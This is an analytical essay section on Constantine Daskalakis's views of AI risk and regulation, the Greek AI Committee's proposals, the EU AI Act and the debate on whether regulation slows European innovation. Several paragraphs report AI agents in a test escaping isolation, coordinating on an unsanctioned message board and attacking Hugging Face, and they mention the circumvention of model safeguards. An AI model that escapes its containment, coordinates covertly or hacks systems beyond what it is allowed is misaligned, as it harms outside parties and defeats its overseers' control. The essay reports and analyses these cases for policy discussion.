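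Verdi gives too little evidence for his own choices. Greece is a significant agricultural producer, but so are Spain, Italy and France, which have larger markets for the same tools. On climate, the Blueprint warns that AI is difficult to apply to civil protection because historical data is sparse and some of it is sensitive. Greece has suffered severe fires, but training a model takes many examples, and those from California may be just as good.

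Shipping looks stronger than either. According to the Committee, Greek shipping is already world-class, and the Greek company Signal Group has more than half of the world market for its AI shipping products. But shipping is not among the six areas that the Committee suggested for the AI Factory, nor is it a priority of Pharos. One of the Committee's criteria was that a field should affect large numbers of citizens, which favors health care over shipping. That criterion is fair for public services, but it is a poor way to choose an export industry, which depends on whether foreigners will pay.

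Subsidized computing calls for more specialization than research does. Nobody can predict which method will matter in ten years, and a researcher in Athens who improves a general technique helps both shipping and medicine, so Greece would gain little by limiting Archimedes to a single industry such as olives. Pharos, however, has €30 million and a fixed number of chips, so the computing time it gives to one project is unavailable to others. Greece could fund good researchers in many fields and still reserve most of Daedalus for one or two industries, if it is willing to give the others less than they want.

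## Regulation and innovation

Daskalakis has said much less about regulation than about research and investment. He has made no known comment on the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The closest evidence is his September 2026 interview with Alekos Lidorikis of AMNA, which dealt more with the risks of AI than with how governments should respond to them.

### The September 2026 interview

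Κομνηνού (2026), in *Καμπανάκι από τον Κωνσταντίνο Δασκαλάκη*, settles the conflict between reports of this interview by quoting Daskalakis directly in Greek. He called the danger of essentially losing control of a system "still hypothetical" and the danger of unpredictable or unwanted behavior "already real." Skai.gr published the same quotation. The headline on Zachioti's HuffPost Greece article therefore reversed what he said.

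Daskalakis doubts that anyone will ever be able to fully certify the reliability of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Aviation authorities can certify an aircraft because engineers know most of the ways it can fail and can test for them. If nobody can do the same for a language model, a law that demands proof of safety amounts to a ban, and regulators have to control where people use the model and what systems and data it can access.

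Daskalakis also said that the danger depends heavily on how a model is used. When someone uses a model to search the academic literature, the worst outcome may be an invented source or a distorted summary, which a careful user can catch. A request for help designing dangerous materials is far more serious. Ζαφειροπούλου reported his concern that people can get around a model's safeguards, especially when the model is open, so that anyone can download and alter it.

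Daskalakis was most worried about agents, AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with little supervision. He thinks events can escape all control unless agents run in strictly isolated environments, off the internet. That sounds closer to the HuffPost headline, but he seems to have meant a single incident, and Skai.gr specifies that the hypothetical danger is a complete and final loss of control.

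His example was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026 during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The incident supports his warning but also exposes a weakness in his remedy, because isolation was already part of the plan and failed.

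Ζαφειροπούλου reported that Daskalakis did not think a slowdown by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would be enough, because powerful open models are already available. He is right about those models, since no government can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. But a slowdown could still delay stronger, unreleased models and give defenders more time.

The evidence that he wants new laws is thin. According to the software-generated summary at the top of HuffPost's article, he called for strict safeguards and regulatory frameworks, and for defenses that use AI. HuffPost warns that the summary may contain errors. Skai.gr mentions strict safeguards in its subheading but no regulation. A company can adopt a safeguard, such as cutting an agent off from the internet, without any law requiring it. It is therefore fair to say that he wants strong safeguards, but only probable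 that he wants governments to impose them.

### The positions of the Committee and the prime minister

The Committee wanted regulation. In the Blueprint, Daskalakis and colleagues call for a "forward-looking, adaptable and transparent regulatory framework that embraces innovation," and for rules that weigh the benefits of AI against its risks. They name deeper inequality, social division and the erosion of democracy among those risks.

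Most of this is hard to disagree with, so it is of limited use to a legislator. The Committee is more specific when it asks for oversight suited to each kind of system and field of use. An AI tool that recommends museum exhibits would need less supervision than one that helps a judge. This fits Daskalakis's later point that the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

Two of the Committee's other principles are harder to satisfy. It wants policy to adapt as AI changes, but it also wants regulation to be stable and predictable. A start-up that has spent a year preparing for one set of rules will not welcome new ones the next year, even if they are better. The Committee also wants people affected by an AI system to be able to understand how it reaches decisions. If large language models are as complex and unpredictable as Daskalakis says, they may never fully meet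 that standard, and a public agency would have to accept a partial explanation or use a simpler system.

The Committee states that no single country can regulate AI effectively, and wants Greece to work through the EU, the United Nations and the OECD. Its proposed global forum on AI ethics, paired with an observatory for the democratic process, fits that aim. Greece could host the forum cheaply, and the Committee included the Oxford ethicist John Tasioulas. But governments have held international AI summits since the British one at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the OECD adopted AI principles in 2019. A Greek forum would need a task that others are neglecting, such as testing how AI affects elections in countries whose languages have few speakers. The forum could not bind companies, and without such a task it would probably produce only declarations.

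Prime Minister Mitsotakis put the balance in his own way when Daskalakis interviewed him in July 2025. He wanted rules that are flexible in some areas and strict in others, and gave the mental health of children and adolescents as a case for strictness, according to Proto Thema. He also feared that fake videos would cause turmoil at the next Greek election, and said Greece would follow Denmark in protecting people's control over their own image. The article reports no reply from Daskalakis to any of this. He was there to ask questions, so his silence isn't agreement. (The article does call him president of the Committee, so he still held the chair eight months after the Blueprint.)

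### What the AI Act requires

Greece has only limited freedom to choose which areas are flexible, because the AI Act applies directly in every member state. The Act sorts AI systems mainly by how people use them:

- It bans some uses outright, including social scoring and AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause significant harm. Κουμεντάκης (2026), in *Κανονισμός για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a column for the Cretan news site Cretalive, explains that nobody may sell such systems, put them into service or use them.
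- It treats other uses as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, deciding who gets credit and grading students. Providers must manage risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible.
- It requires some systems, such as chatbots and tools for making deepfakes, to disclose that AI is involved.
- It leaves most other uses, such as spam filters, almost untouched.

This approach largely agrees with Daskalakis's view that risk depends on use. On paper, the Act also avoids the problem of proof that he raised, because it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy from high-risk systems rather than a guarantee. Standards bodies and courts will have to decide what level is appropriate for a model whose failures nobody can predict.

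The Act also covers software much older than ChatGPT. Banks and employers used statistical scoring long before the current interest in AI, and even simple scoring systems can treat people unfairly. Daskalakis made a related point at The Upfront Initiative in Athens, where he said the most widespread misconception about AI is that it appeared only two years ago, Euro2day reported.

Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks. Since August 2025, companies that release new ones have had to document them, inform the firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open models are exempt from some of these duties. The Act presumes that the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, pose a systemic risk. Their developers, whether the models are open or closed, must also test them for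 dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

Few Greek researchers will come near that threshold. Greece's Daedalus supercomputer, with a planned speed of 89 petaflops, would take about three and a half years to reach it using the whole machine. AI training uses less precise, faster arithmetic, so the real time might be less than a year, but Daedalus has other users. The Act also exempts models that developers build solely for scientific research. It therefore mostly doesn't cover the basic research that Daskalakis recommends until a researcher turns the result into a product. Data protection law can still restrict research before then, for example when a project needs hospital records.

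The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The €15 million limit applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could therefore in theory be fined more than its annual turnover, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate.

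An early case under the Act may involve the kind of incident that worried Daskalakis. On December 4, 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the law would be weakest during testing, which is when the Hugging Face attack happened.

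Meanwhile, the EU has postponed the duties that would affect the most businesses. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, delays the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. It delays those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The amendment also bans apps that create nude images of people without their consent and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, a ban that took effect on December 2, 2026. These changes resemble Mitsotakis's request for more time for business and firm limits where the harm is plain.

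### Whether regulation holds Europe back

Philip Meissner, a professor at ESCP Business School in Berlin who founded its European Center for Digital Competitiveness, argues that regulation does hold Europe back. The general argument for this view is that complying with regulation has fixed costs. A company with ten employees needs much the same legal advice as one with ten thousand, so the burden falls hardest on the start-ups that Europe wants to grow.

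The best evidence comes from an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019 and found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave and that the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the apps that left may have been worthless or intrusive, but the fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because nobody can tell in advance which would have succeeded. The study covers only phone apps, though, and AI companies have very different costs.

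In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Arthur Mensch of Mistral, asked the EU to pause the AI Act for two years. Companies usually prefer fewer rules, so their request is weak evidence of how much harm the Act does. But Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large models, is well placed to know what compliance costs.

Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, disagrees. Her paper *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) attributes Europe's lag mainly to a fragmented digital market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and a failure to attract enough foreign talent. Mario Draghi's 2024 report for the European Commission, *The Future of European Competitiveness*, supports the point about capital. According to the report, funds in the EU raise 5 percent of the world's venture capital, compared with 52 percent for funds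 in the United States.

Bankruptcy law matters because most start-ups fail. A founder who could spend years paying off the debts of a failed company has good reason to choose a safer project or a salaried job. In the United States, an individual who files for the simplest kind of bankruptcy can often clear most debts within a few months. A 2019 EU directive requires member states to give honest entrepreneurs a full discharge within three years, which improved on the law in some countries but is still slower than the American process.

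The timing also supports Bradford's view. Amazon, Google and Facebook were all founded well before the GDPR applied, and Europe had failed to produce rivals by then. The AI Act's high-risk rules still don't apply, so compliance with them cannot have caused the present gap. Investors may have held back in anticipation of the rules, and Europe had a weaker data protection law from 1995, so regulation can't be ruled out as a cause, but the timing makes it unlikely to be the main one.

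American companies must also obey the AI Act when they sell in Europe, but the rules still put European start-ups at a disadvantage. An American start-up can grow large at home before it has to comply, while a Greek start-up must comply from its first customer. This is the best argument on Meissner's side. It applies more to small companies that sell AI for hiring or medicine than to the race for frontier models, where the shortage of capital and compute is a much larger obstacle than the cost of compliance.

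The two sides share some common ground on fragmentation. Draghi counted about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. A founder who has to deal with several of those regulators faces both too much regulation and an incomplete single market, so the experience could support either professor's argument. A clear EU-wide rule, enforced the same way everywhere, might help more than a weaker rule interpreted in 27 different ways.

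Daskalakis's statements fit Bradford's view better, though they don't amount to an endorsement. When he explains what Greece lacks, he talks about investment and a research community, as in his June 2026 remarks reported by Naftemporiki. He has not publicly blamed the AI Act or the GDPR for Europe's position. In 2018 he complained that legislation was too slow, not too strict. But he has said nothing on record about bankruptcy law, and the Blueprint's call for rules that embrace innovation implies that badly designed rules could do harm.

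He would probably accept some loss of innovation for the sake of safety. Keeping agents isolated and off the internet, as he advised in September, would make many of them less useful, because much of what businesses want from an agent is the ability to send messages, look things up and buy things online. He has not said who should decide when an agent is safe enough to release from isolation.
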